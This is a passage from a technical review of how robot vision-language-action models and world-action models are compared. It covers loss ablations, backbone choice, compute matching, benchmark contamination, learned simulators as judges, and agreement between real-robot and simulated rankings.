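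Moving from one simulator to the other almost certainly didn't make the model more robust. Most of RoboTwin's usual training demonstrations are randomised, so its training data already included clutter and strange lighting. Ma and colleagues point out that the randomised score doesn't show that a robot can generalise from tidy scenes to messy ones.

Systems can also differ in how much the camera position varied in their training data. A policy trained only on LIBERO demonstrations has had images from a single external camera position. A policy also trained on data from many other robots has probably had images from dozens of angles, and a video generator has been trained on footage from moving cameras. A benchmark could record whether each factor, such as camera position, varied in the task demonstrations, in the general robot data and in the backbone's training data. The last entry would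 often have to be "probably", because few people outside the company that trained the backbone can check.

### Just Action Models

Changing one part of a system while keeping the rest fixed is a better way to find out which parts matter. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) argues that the usual comparison between a VLA and a WAM combines three separate choices: which pretrained backbone to start from, what to learn from the recorded future, and which parts of the network to keep at run time.

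A plain VLA learns only to reproduce the demonstrated actions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VLA}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$$

A WAM adds a loss for generating the images that followed in the recording:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WAM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} + \lambda_G \mathcal{L}_G$$

The Just Action Model (JAM) replaces this with a loss for predicting a compressed description of those images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JAM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} + \lambda_F \mathcal{L}_F$$

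The weights $\lambda_G$ and $\lambda_F$ set how much the extra loss counts. To compute $\mathcal{L}_F$, a frozen network encodes the recorded future frames. A small prediction head then tries to produce the same encodings from the backbone's features for the current frame:

$$\mathcal{L}_F = 1 - \underset{k,\,n}{\text{mean}}\ \cos\left(\hat{g}_{k,n},\, g_{k,n}\right)$$

Here $g_{k,n}$ is the encoding of image patch $n$ at future position $k$, $\hat{g}_{k,n}$ is the prediction, and the mean is over all patches and positions used in training. The loss is zero when each prediction points in the same direction as its encoding. If the demonstration shows the pot going onto the stove, the backbone has to extract information from the current image that helps predict this. After training, the researchers discard the frozen network and the prediction head, so neither adds computation when the robot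 runs.

Yu and colleagues tried these losses on Fast-WAM and ImageWAM, two WAM architectures that already skip generation at run time. ImageWAM uses an image editor as its backbone. For each architecture, they kept the demonstrations, optimiser and number of updates the same. The table gives success rates on a fixed sample of 1,506 LIBERO-Plus cases.

| Learned in addition to actions | Fast-WAM architecture (%) | ImageWAM architecture (%) |
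|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.55 | 61.35 |
| Generating the future video or image | 55.31 | 65.27 |
| Features of the current frame | 44.62 | 69.65 |
| Future features from a pretrained copy of the backbone | 55.58 | 79.95 |
| Future features from an untrained copy of the backbone | 58.63 | 72.51 |
| Future features from the image compressor | 64.54 | 76.43 |

On the Fast-WAM architecture, training the network to predict the future clearly helps, even when it doesn't generate video. Predicting features of the current frame does no better than learning actions alone, so the gain isn't simply due to having an extra loss. On the ImageWAM architecture, however, predicting features of the current frame already adds 8 points, and predicting future features adds about 10 more.

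JAM's score of 64.54%, compared with 55.31% for video generation, comes from the best of several prediction targets, the output of the compressor that turns images into a small grid of numbers before they enter the video generator. With features from the pretrained backbone, the best target for ImageWAM, JAM scored 55.58%, about the same as video generation. The larger gain is unlikely to be luck, since three training runs with the compressor averaged 64.61% and varied by less than a point. But the best target differs between the two architectures, so someone starting with a third wouldn't know which to choose.

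Features from an untrained network work surprisingly well as prediction targets. The network still encodes different images differently and consistently, so the backbone can learn to predict the encodings. The backbone itself does need pretraining. On ordinary LIBERO, replacing Fast-WAM's pretrained backbone with a randomly initialized one cut JAM's success rate from 97.65% to 84.40% with untrained targets, and from 97.45% to 71.15% with pretrained ones. This is good evidence that any account of a system's training data should include the data used to pretrain its backbone.

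Yu and colleagues trained their own copy of Fast-WAM as a baseline, and it scored 55.31%. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, a released Fast-WAM checkpoint scored higher, averaging 70.69% over the six non-language factors of LIBERO-Plus and 66.99% on language. The test samples may differ, but a gap this large suggests differences in training or in the test software. The gap doesn't undermine the comparison within the study, where both versions had the same set-up, but 64.54% is not necessarily an improvement on the released checkpoint.

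The choice of loss made little difference on RoboTwin, where JAM scored 91.4% with the Fast-WAM architecture and Fast-WAM itself scored 91.2%. Learning about the future may help most when the demonstrations don't cover the test conditions, and RoboTwin's 27,500 demonstrations cover them well.

### Changing the backbone

Yu and colleagues then used the same kind of loss with other backbones. On LIBERO-Plus, the vision-language model Qwen3.5-2B reached 81.14%, and ImageWAM's generative backbone reached 79.95%. That difference, about 18 of 1,506 episodes, could easily be due to chance. DINOv2-L, an image encoder that neither generates images nor handles language, scored 70.39%.

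A vision-language backbone and a generative one can perform equally well after similar training, but the two generative backbones differ by 15 points. Anyone who compared Qwen with only one of them would have concluded either that the two kinds of backbone are equal or that vision-language models are far better.

These results don't show how much each kind of pretraining contributes, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The backbones differ in size, in how they process text, and in how the action network reads their features. The Fast-WAM version also predicts 32 actions at a time, while the others predict 16.

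The gain from learning about the future also varied widely, from 19 points for each of the generative backbones to 4 for Qwen and 2 for DINOv2-L. Qwen scored 77.03% with the action loss alone, 12 points above ImageWAM with its image-generation loss. Most of Qwen's gain came from unfamiliar backgrounds and layouts, while its score on unfamiliar start positions fell from 68% to 61%. Despite its training on language, Qwen scored only 72% on reworded instructions, compared with 85% and 93% for the generative backbones.

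In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared nine vision-language backbones under much tighter control. They gave each one the same small action network, which added less than 1% to its parameters, and used the same learning rate, batch size and number of updates for all nine on each benchmark. Each policy received one camera image and no joint readings. In CALVIN, one of the three benchmarks, the robot attempts five tasks in a row, and the score is the number it completes before failing. SimplerEnv uses simulation to test policies trained on real-robot demonstrations.

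| Backbone | Parameters (billions) | CALVIN (tasks out of 5) | SimplerEnv (%) | LIBERO-Long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9 | 3.51 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 8.3 | 4.06 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3VL-30B-A3B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |

Kosmos-2 ranked last of the nine vision-language models on CALVIN but first on SimplerEnv. The largest model didn't lead on any of the three benchmarks. Models that were better at answering questions about images also tended to do better on CALVIN, but not on the other two. Switching the vision-language model can change a VLA's score by more than 10 points, which is more than many published gaps between VLAs and WAMs.

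Pretraining still mattered a great deal. Without it, Qwen2.5VL-3B fell from 3.86 tasks to 1.38 on CALVIN and from 48% to 16% on SimplerEnv. But none of the seven kinds of additional training that seemed relevant to robots produced a backbone that did better than the original on CALVIN. These included pointing at objects, judging distances and answering 667,000 questions about robot recordings. The amount of robot-related data is thus a poor measure of a system's advantage.

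Extra training did help when it taught Qwen3VL-4B's image encoder to predict robot actions. With that encoder then frozen, the final policy scored 45.7% on SimplerEnv, compared with 27.6% with the original encoder frozen. When the encoder was free to change throughout, the same extra training added only 3 points, so the model could learn most of the same things during ordinary fine-tuning.

### A drone comparison with the same data

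Two systems trained on the same demonstrations can still differ in many other ways. *WorldVLN* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a WAM for drones that follow spoken-style instructions such as "land at the sculpture on the right side". The model predicts a compressed version of the next few seconds of flight, converts it into waypoints, and updates its record with the real images after flying them. The paper compares it with OpenVLA on UAV-Flow, a benchmark of short flights, using the same training and test splits and the same action scaling. WorldVLN succeeded on 79.1% of fixed-wording instructions and OpenVLA on 65.6%.

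The training differed in several ways:

| | WorldVLN | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum supervised updates | 26,000 | 100,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0005 |
| Examples per update | About 8 clips of 49 frames | 8 single steps |
| Reinforcement learning afterwards | Up to 3,000 iterations | None |

Neither the number of supervised updates nor the number of frames processed is a fair measure of learning efficiency on its own. Zhao and colleagues present WorldVLN's smaller number of updates, about a quarter of OpenVLA's, as a sign that it learns more efficiently. But each WorldVLN update covered roughly 390 frames, compared with eight for OpenVLA. In total, WorldVLN processed about 10 million frames and OpenVLA 0.8 million, many of them repeats in both cases.

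The reinforcement learning probably matters more. In this stage, WorldVLN flew each practice task four times in the simulator and was rewarded for staying close to the expert's path and ending near the target. Zhao and colleagues report that this added more than 10 points after supervised training had nearly levelled off. If that applies to the 79.1% average, the supervised version scored at most about 69%, and its lead over OpenVLA was no more than 3.5 points. Reinforcement learning isn't specific to WAMs either. Zhang and colleagues cite SimpleVLA-RL, which uses it to make a VLA more robust.

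WorldVLN reports a more convincing comparison, between two versions of its system with the same backbone and action decoder. The version that predicted the flight one segment at a time, adding real images after each segment, scored at least 5.7 points higher than the version that predicted the whole sequence at once. This supports closed-loop updating, which VLAs also do, rather than world models as such. WorldVLN did not include extensive tests with different random seeds.

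### Why equal updates are not equal compute

An update is one adjustment of the model's weights after it has processed a batch of examples. The total computation behind a policy is roughly

$$C = C_{\text{backbone}} + C_{\text{robot}} + U \times B \times c$$

where $C_{\text{backbone}}$ is the cost of pretraining the backbone, $C_{\text{robot}}$ is the cost of any general robot training, $U$ is the number of fine-tuning updates, $B$ is the number of examples in each batch and $c$ is the computation per example. Studies that match the number of updates match only $U$.

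Ma and colleagues used the same $U$ and $B$ for every version of ABot-M0 they trained on RoboTwin. Each version had 150,000 updates, with 64 examples per update, on four H200 GPUs, and no general robot training.

| Backbone | GPU-hours | Average RoboTwin success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 174 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 213 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 214 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 288 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 394 | 85.5 |
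| Qwen3.5-9B | 509 | 83.8 |

The version that used the most compute took 2.9 times as many GPU-hours as the one that used the least, and scored 3 points higher. It did no better than the 2-billion-parameter versions, which took less than half as many GPU-hours. With the 9B version's GPU-hours, the smallest model could have had nearly 440,000 updates. No one has tested whether that would close the gap, but the training loss of all six versions was still falling near the end. Each version was trained only once, so differences of a point or less mean little.

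GPU-hours depend on the software as well as the model. The two 4B versions scored the same, but Qwen3.5-4B took 37% longer to train. Ma and colleagues recorded missing acceleration components and a slower PyTorch fallback, so a different installation might have made the two training times much closer.

Comparing update counts can mislead even more when batch sizes differ. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on RoboTwin for 60,000 updates, about twice as many as the 29,355 in the Fast-WAM recipe that Yu and colleagues followed. But π0.5 used batches of 64 examples and the Fast-WAM recipe used batches of 1,024, so π0.5 processed about 3.8 million examples, compared with 30 million. Ma and colleagues count 6.1 million time steps in the RoboTwin training data. If each example is one time step, π0.5 completed less than two thirds of one pass through the data, while the Fast-WAM recipe made about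 five passes.

π0.5 had the advantage of earlier robot training, so it may have needed less. Still, its low RoboTwin score could partly reflect a short fine-tuning run. Yu and colleagues' Qwen-based policy had no earlier robot training, went through the data five times and scored 89.8%. The published score they list for π0.5 is 79.8%.

The length of training can also change which method wins. After 10,000 updates, Fast-WAM beat JAM with pretrained-backbone targets by 55.25% to 48.47% on LIBERO-Plus. After 20,000, the two were level. But JAM's updates are cheaper, because its backbone processes only the current frame. Yu and colleagues estimate 4.19 trillion operations per example, compared with 15.52 trillion for Fast-WAM, if JAM's target encodings have already been computed and stored. On that estimate, JAM with 20,000 updates used little more than half the computation of Fast-WAM with 10,000,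 and scored about the same. Fast-WAM looks better if one matches the number of updates at 10,000, and JAM looks better if one matches computation. (The estimate leaves out the one-off cost of making the stored encodings.)

### Five ways to match two systems

Each rule for a fair comparison answers a different question.

| What the test holds equal | Question it answers | Who it disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
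| Nothing: released systems as they are | Which system should someone download today? | Methods whose developers had little data or released no suitable checkpoint |
| Fine-tuning data | Which system does most with these demonstrations? | Systems with less pretraining, or ones that could also learn from data the rule excludes |
| Total compute | Which method does most with a given amount of computation? | Large models and those with expensive backbones |
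| Cost to the user | Which system is the best value? | Methods for which no one has yet paid for large-scale pretraining, and systems that are expensive to run |
| Tuning effort | Which method works best after the same number of attempts? | New methods that are sensitive to their settings |

Testing released systems is the easiest option and the most useful for a buyer, but it favours the best-funded method. It also limits the comparison to systems that the testers have the resources to run. Zhang and colleagues left out DreamZero, a WAM with a 14-billion-parameter backbone, because its checkpoint would have needed expensive retraining for either benchmark and took more than 15 minutes to warm up.

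A laboratory can find out which system adapts best to its own robot by fine-tuning each one on the same data, but the choice of data can determine the result. Policies have an advantage if the data contains only successful demonstrations, and planners do if it contains only failures, as in the real-robot test of World Action Planner.

Matching total compute is almost impossible in practice. Developers seldom publish $C_{\text{backbone}}$ in full, and evaluators must decide how much of it to attribute to the robot system when, for example, the backbone is a video generator also used to make films and advertisements. Most studies could match fine-tuning compute instead, as long as they say so, but this would favour systems with more pretraining.

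The user pays for collecting demonstrations, fine-tuning and running the robot, so which system is cheapest depends on the price of each. In Ma and colleagues' test, moving from the 0.8B backbone to Qwen3-VL-4B takes 114 more GPU-hours and raises success by 5 points. The extra compute would cost about $340 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Recording RoboTwin's 27,500 demonstrations by hand, at one a minute, would take a person 458 hours. A system that needs half as many demonstrations could easily be worth a much larger training bill. Slow planners and WAMs that generate video before every action would cost more to run.

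Tuning effort gets the least attention. Yu and colleagues tried four weights for JAM's extra loss on the Fast-WAM architecture, and only one of them beat Fast-WAM on ordinary LIBERO. They also tried several prediction heads and several depths at which to apply the loss. Fast-WAM kept its published recipe, which its developers had presumably tuned, so the comparison isn't necessarily unfair, but the number of attempts on each side is unknown. Using one setting for every system doesn't solve the problem, since it may happen to suit one of them. *VLM4VLA* checked for this by trying four learning rates on three of its backbones, and the ranking on CALVIN stayed the same. A fair rule would give each method the same number of trial runs on a separate set of tasks and then test each method's best configuration once.

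The best way to find out whether predicting the future helps is to keep the backbone, data and updates the same and change only the loss, as Yu and colleagues did in their first experiment. A company choosing a robot has little use for that experiment and should compare costs.

### Training and tuning on the test

All of these rules assume that the test is new to the systems. Contamination occurs when test scenes, or near copies of them, end up in the training data. LIBERO has been public since 2023, so a large robot dataset could include recordings of its tasks, and a web-scale dataset could include videos of them. A robot might then put the pot on the stove partly because it had trained on that scene. Removing the benchmark from the fine-tuning data doesn't solve the problem if the backbone was pretrained on it.

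Developers can check robot datasets for benchmark recordings and publish a list of the data they used. For web video, it is more practical to test on objects and scenes created after the backbone's training ended. Changing only the lighting or camera in a LIBERO scene helps less, because the task and its solution stay the same.

If a kitchen robot's camera often gets bumped, its developers ought to train it with moved cameras. But its score on moved cameras then measures how well it handles a kind of change it has seen in training. Fei and colleagues' retrained OpenVLA-OFT, for example, gained far more on moved cameras than on start positions, which its new data did not vary. Ranking this version against a policy trained only on the original scenes would mostly compare their training data. It would be better to list them separately and to leave at least one kind of change out of everyone's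 training.

Tuning on the benchmark can inflate a score even when the training data is clean. *VLM4VLA* tested every saved checkpoint with three ways of executing the action chunk and reported the best score. On SimplerEnv, that means choosing the best of up to 30 scores from ten checkpoints, each score based on only 96 trials. If the scores were independent and the true success rate were always 50%, the best would be about 60% by luck alone. The inflation is probably smaller, because checkpoints from the same run behave alike, and it affects all nine backbones. But *VLM4VLA* tested π0 ten times as often per task, because its actions vary randomly from run to run, so luck could raise its best score less.

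## Simulators, learned simulators and real robots

A policy that puts the pot on the stove in 98% of simulated episodes may do much worse with a real pot. Most scores that compare VLAs with WAMs come from physics simulators, which use equations to calculate how objects move. Researchers can also test a policy on a real robot or inside a world model, which generates the images that the robot's cameras would record. Each kind of test has its own errors, some of which could favour one kind of system.

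### What physics simulators leave out

A physics simulator can start a thousand episodes from exactly the same arrangement of objects, change one thing at a time, and record every position and force. Its results are easy to repeat. For *RoboDojo*, a benchmark with simulated and real tasks, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran three policies on three GPUs of the same model. The standard deviation of each policy's overall success rate across GPUs was half a percentage point or less.

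Simulated images are a weaker point, because a simulated kitchen lacks much of the glare and sensor noise of a real one and may look unfamiliar to a policy that learned from photographs. Contact is even harder to simulate, because simulators only approximate friction and how soft objects deform. A grip that holds a pot in simulation might slip in reality. The low-level controller can differ too. A simulated arm may follow each command almost exactly, while a real arm responds late and overshoots a little, and these errors add up over a long task.

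SimplerEnv, a simulated test for policies trained on real-robot data, minimizes the differences in images and control between simulation and real robots. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reports that SimplerEnv results correlate highly with those on real robots.

### Checking a simulator against reality

To check a simulator, researchers run the same policies in it and on a real robot, then compare the two sets of success rates. *SimFoundry* (2026) describes the two usual measures. The Pearson correlation, $r$, is 1 when the simulated scores rise in a straight line with the real ones. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which SimplerEnv also uses, measures how serious the ranking mistakes are. For $N$ policies with real scores $x_i$ and simulated scores $y_i$,

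$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{j}\ |x_i - x_j|\ \mathbb{I}\left[(x_i < x_j) \neq (y_i < y_j)\right]$$

For each policy, this metric finds the other policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest gap in real-world performance between that policy and any of them. It then averages these gaps over all policies. A score of zero means that the simulator ranks every pair correctly.

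Suppose three systems try to put the pot on the stove, and two simulators try to predict how well they will do.

| | Real robot (%) | Simulator 1 (%) | Simulator 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 60 | 95 |
| System B | 70 | 65 | 90 |
| System C | 20 | 10 | 85 |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| MMRV | | 0.067 | 0 |
| Average error (points) | | 11.7 | 33.3 |

Simulator 1 has the higher correlation but swaps the top two, A and B. Their success rates on the real robot differ by 10 points, so each contributes 0.10 and C contributes nothing, which gives an MMRV of 0.20 / 3, or 0.067. The correlation is still high because C scores far below the others both in the simulator and on the real robot. Simulator 2 ranks all three correctly, but it gives C a success rate of 85% when the real rate is 20%. A study should therefore report the average error as well as the correlation and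 MMRV.

The number of policies matters too. A simulator that ranked policies at random would get the order right one time in six with three policies, but only about once in 40,000 with eight.

### Testing a policy inside a world model

Building a good physics simulation of a kitchen takes a lot of work. A learned simulator needs only a photograph of the kitchen to start from, plus a world model trained on enough robot video. The test then runs as a loop:

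1. The policy receives the first image and the instruction, and outputs some actions.
2. The world model takes the image and the actions, and generates what the cameras would record next.
3. The policy receives the generated images and outputs its next actions, and so on until the episode ends.
4. A person or a vision-language model watches the video and decides whether the robot completed the task.

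*WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested four policies (Diffusion Policy, OpenVLA, DexVLA and π0) on a real two-armed robot. It then used the video generator Wan 2.1, fine-tuned on 1,400 real recordings, to predict the results. Averaged over three tasks, the correlation with real success rates was 0.94 and the MMRV was 0.044. A physics simulator scored 0.41 and 0.261 on the same tasks.

However, their world model receives the policy's internal features from just before the action output, not the actions themselves, and it learned to interpret those features from examples produced by a pool of policies. With one alternative encoding of the actions, the correlation was −0.86, so better policies mostly got lower scores. A policy whose features weren't used to train the world model might also get a meaningless score.

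In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which properties make a world model good for evaluating policies. They joined 324,000 generated video segments from over 100 teams in a public challenge into complete episodes of about 20 to 30 segments. People scored each episode from 0 to 3, based on whether its outcome matched the real one and how realistic it looked. World models that kept objects looking the same from frame to frame tended to get higher scores (correlation 0.88). Background stability was negatively correlated with the scores (−0.45), because a model that ignores the actions and generates a motionless video has a perfectly stable background.

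The researchers then built their own world model, GigaWorld-1. On four tasks, its predicted success rates were closer to the real ones than those predicted by models from the challenge, which often overestimated success. Their headline improvement of 14.9% is over Wan 2.2 on an average of six video measures, including image quality and aesthetic quality, and not in predicting success rates. They compare predicted and real success rates in plots by task and subtask, not with a correlation across a set of policies.

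Four of five later studies report higher correlations than *WorldEval*. *RoboWorld* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared their world models with results from RoboArena, a network of laboratories that test policies on real robots. *Physical Canvas* (2026) used its own real-robot trials on four tasks. *PrimeSim* (2026) and *BWM* (2026) used physics simulators as the reference, so their correlations don't measure agreement with real robots.

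| Study | Policies | Reference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WorldEval* | 4 | Real robot | 0.94 |
| *RoboWorld* | 8 | Real robots | 0.99 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | Real robots | 0.98 |
| *Physical Canvas* | 3 | Real robot | 0.89 |
| *PrimeSim* | 8 | LIBERO simulator | 0.99 |
| *BWM* | 5 | RoboTwin simulator | 0.98 |

The *RoboWorld* result is the strongest of these because it covers the most policies of the studies that used real robots as the reference. Running all eight policies took only 100 GPU-hours, and agreement improved as the number of trials rose. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* gave its world model an easier problem by supplying the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, instead of having the model exchange images and actions with the policy. Those actions appear to have come from the real sessions. If so, they may reveal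 the outcome, since an arm that goes back for a second attempt probably missed the first time.

High correlations are also easier to get when the policies differ widely in ability. The eight policies in *PrimeSim* were versions of OpenVLA-OFT with success rates from 29% to 85%. Comparing a good VLA with an equally good WAM is much harder, and none of these correlations shows that a learned simulator can do it.

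The choice of world model also affects the correlation. For the same five versions of π0.5, *BWM* lists values from 0.48 with a version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5 to 0.99 with Ctrl-World.

### Failed grasps shown as successes

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven world models against recordings of 335 real episodes, in which two kinds of robot and human hands picked fruit, hung towels, poured water and pulled drawers. Each model receives the first image and the recorded actions and generates the rest of the video. In the episodes that people controlled, about 40% of the attempts failed, so a model that always predicts success does badly.

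The models often did predict success. In one example, the real gripper closes on nothing, while the generated video shows it picking up the fruit. The benchmark also scores how closely the generated arm and objects follow their real positions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Over the first 30 seconds on the AgiBot G2 robot, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the manipulated object, while IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. All seven models scored higher for the arm, probably because the actions largely determine where the arm goes. Predicting where the fruit goes also requires predicting whether the gripper has a firm hold on it.

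Predictions also got worse the further ahead they ran. GE-Sim 2.0, the best model on this robot, scored 72.5 for predicting the right outcomes over 30 seconds and 60.3 over the full two minutes. Cosmos 3 fell from 53.1 to 33.4. GE-Sim 2.0 had an advantage because its backbone had trained on the AgiBot G1, a similar robot. Its overall lead over the next-best model was about 20 points on the AgiBot G2 and 7 on the other robot, YAM.

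*WorldOracle* replays fixed actions, so the world model's mistakes can't change what the robot does next, as they can when a policy chooses the actions. If the generated image wrongly shows the fruit in the gripper, the policy will carry on to the bowl, whereas a real robot with an empty gripper might have tried again. The episode then counts as a success, even though the policy should have failed or had to recover.

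World models can predict success for actions that fail, likely because they are trained mostly on successful demonstrations. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) took actions that fail in LIBERO and had world models predict the result. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model predicted success for 80% of them. Adding examples of failed actions to the training data cut this to an average of 38%.

*DreamTrue* (2026) found that its baseline world model overrated policies most clearly where real success was low, because the model turned failed grasps into completed tasks. *GroundedDream* (2026) found the same pattern with Ctrl-World, which overrated weak versions of a policy more than strong ones. Overrating every policy by the same amount would leave the ranking right, but this uneven error makes the policies look more alike than they are. A high correlation doesn't rule out the error, since Ctrl-World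 had the highest correlation in *BWM*'s list.

Learned simulators can also underrate policies. A version of Wan 2.2 that *PrimeSim* used for comparison scored the three best policies 12 to 18 points too low.

### When the judge and a contestant share a backbone

Some policies now contain video generators, so a learned simulator may share errors with the policies it tests. The simulator GigaWorld-1 and the policy Fast-WAM were both built from Wan. If Wan tends to predict that a loose grip on a pot handle will hold, Fast-WAM may choose a loose grip, and a simulator built on Wan may then show the pot rising. π0.5 also makes mistakes, but they are less likely to match the simulator's. Shared training data could have a similar effect.

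The problem would be worst for a world-model planner judged by the same model it uses to choose its actions. The planner would pick actions that the model predicts will succeed, and the test would largely confirm those predictions. The vision-language model that decides whether an episode succeeded could also introduce bias. *WorldEval* used Gemini 2.0 for this, and World Action Planner uses Gemini 3.0 Flash to choose its actions. The two versions may make some of the same mistakes.

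Training a policy inside a world model creates a similar problem. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that such a model can't certify the policy by itself, because the policy may have learned to exploit the same model errors that the test is meant to find. In *WorldArena 2.0*, Shang, Tang and colleagues avoided this by training π0.5 in several world models and testing it in the RoboTwin simulator. For pressing a bell, training in the best world model raised success from 44% to 75%, compared with 87% after training in RoboTwin itself.

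No published study appears to have measured the bias from a shared backbone. *GroundedDream* comes closest. It tested versions of a WAM built on Cosmos 3 Edge inside several world models and compared the results with those from a physics simulator. It also tested π0.5 and π0. The results showed that world models can overestimate performance, but not that a shared backbone increases the overestimate.

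An experiment with two judges and two contestants could measure it. One judge would be built on Wan and the other on Cosmos, and both would test Fast-WAM and Cosmos Policy. Real trials would show how much each judge overrates each policy. If $e_{J,P}$ is the success rate of policy $P$ in judge $J$ minus its real success rate, the average bias towards a policy with the judge's own backbone is

$$\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(e_{\text{Wan, Fast-WAM}} - e_{\text{Wan, Cosmos Policy}}\right) - \left(e_{\text{Cosmos, Fast-WAM}} - e_{\text{Cosmos, Cosmos Policy}}\right)\right]$$

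Suppose the Wan judge overrates Fast-WAM by 15 points and Cosmos Policy by 8, while the Cosmos judge overrates them by 9 and 12. The Wan judge's errors then favor Fast-WAM by 7 points and the Cosmos judge's favor Cosmos Policy by 3, so $\beta$ is the average, 5 points. This calculation cancels any general optimism in a judge and any tendency of both judges to overrate the same policy. Adding π0.5 as a third policy would show whether both judges overrate WAMs relative to VLAs. Until someone runs such a test, a learned simulator is a poor choice for deciding between the two.

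### Tests on real robots

Tests on a real robot include real friction, cameras and motors, but no two trials start from exactly the same state. Someone has to reset the scene after every trial, and moving a pot by a centimetre may change the result. That person may also place the pot where it helps the system they hope will win. Cameras get knocked and grippers wear. If wear steadily lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points over a day, a system tested in the afternoon will score about 5 points lower than an equally good one tested in the morning. Alternating trials between the systems removes most of this difference.

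*RoboDojo* has 18 real tasks, such as stacking bowls, inserting a charger and hanging up mugs, with six on each of three two-armed robots. Before each trial, the operator lays a transparent picture of the intended arrangement over the live camera image and moves the objects until the two match. Three people then score each trial without knowing which policy was running. Each policy gets ten trials per task, or 180 in all, which took about 3.4 hours for π0.5.

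Chen and colleagues repeated the whole test three times for three of the policies. Overall success rates had standard deviations of at most 1.3 points. Scores on single tasks varied more, as expected from ten trials.

Developers can take part in *RoboDojo* remotely by running the policy on their own server. This makes testing easier, but the images and actions then travel over a network, which adds delay. In Wen and colleagues' moving-plate test, that delay alone more than halved π0.5's success. A remote benchmark should therefore record the delay of every call to the policy, or run all the policies on a computer next to the robot.

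*RoboArena* (2025) lets evaluators choose their own tasks and scenes instead of standardising them. Evaluators run two policies without knowing which is which and say which did better, and the benchmark combines these preferences into a ranking. According to *RoboColosseum* (2026), the network covers seven academic institutions and made 612 comparisons. The seven policies form 21 pairs, so each pair was compared about 29 times on average. The resulting ranking was closer to an exhaustive reference ranking than the one from ordinary testing at a single site.

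Pairwise testing protects against some kinds of drift. If both policies face the same scene a few minutes apart, a worn gripper affects them about equally. The variety of scenes also makes it hard to tune a policy to the test. But *RoboArena* uses only one type of robot, a Franka arm, and the freedom to choose tasks makes it hard to isolate the effect of a single factor, such as camera position. *RoboColosseum* also uses pairwise tests in one of its tracks, and can use more of its trials on pairs whose ranking is still uncertain. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie et al., 2025) is another large-scale evaluation on real robots, from the robotics company Dexmal and Hugging Face.

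The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) published the first results of its REAL evaluation, the largest recent test, on November 24, 2026. According to 智东西's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026), the real-robot part covered ten models on 50 tasks, with 5,000 trials. That is ten trials per model per task, as in *RoboDojo*. InternVLA-A1.5 came first with 66.56 points. The simulated part had 98 tasks and 42,000 trials, and π0.5 came first with 59.83 points.

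### Whether simulated and real rankings agree

The different winners in REAL don't necessarily mean the simulator was wrong, because the two parts use different tasks and may not include the same ten models. *RoboDojo* gives more detail, with results for ten policies on both its 42-task simulated test and its real-robot test. The scores below include partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Policy | Real success (%) | Real score | Simulated success (%) | Simulated score |
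|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12.8 | 22.9 | 6.9 | 11.4 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 7.2 | 12.0 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| GalaxeaVLA | 4.4 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| X-VLA | 3.3 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 10.1 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 1.7 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| π0 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| StarVLA-α | 1.7 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| DM0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

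The real and simulated rankings agree only partly. Their rank correlation is 0.58, and it falls to 0.42 without π0.5, which came first in both. InternVLA-A1 came second on the real robots and eighth in simulation, but its real-robot result depends heavily on two tasks. Stacking bowls and standing up bottles with the Piper robot accounted for 11 of its 13 successes in 180 trials.

The MMRV for the success rates is 0.032, lower than *WorldEval*'s 0.044, even though the ranking here is much less accurate. The MMRV can't be large when all the real success rates lie between 0% and 13%, so it means little without knowing how far apart the policies' real success rates are.

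These figures show how risky it would be to choose a robot from a simulated leaderboard. They don't measure how realistic the simulator is, because Chen and colleagues didn't design the simulated tasks as copies of the real ones. Some problems were also clearer on the real robots. DM0 often moved so erratically that it needed close supervision or someone to intervene, whereas in simulation such movements only lower the score.

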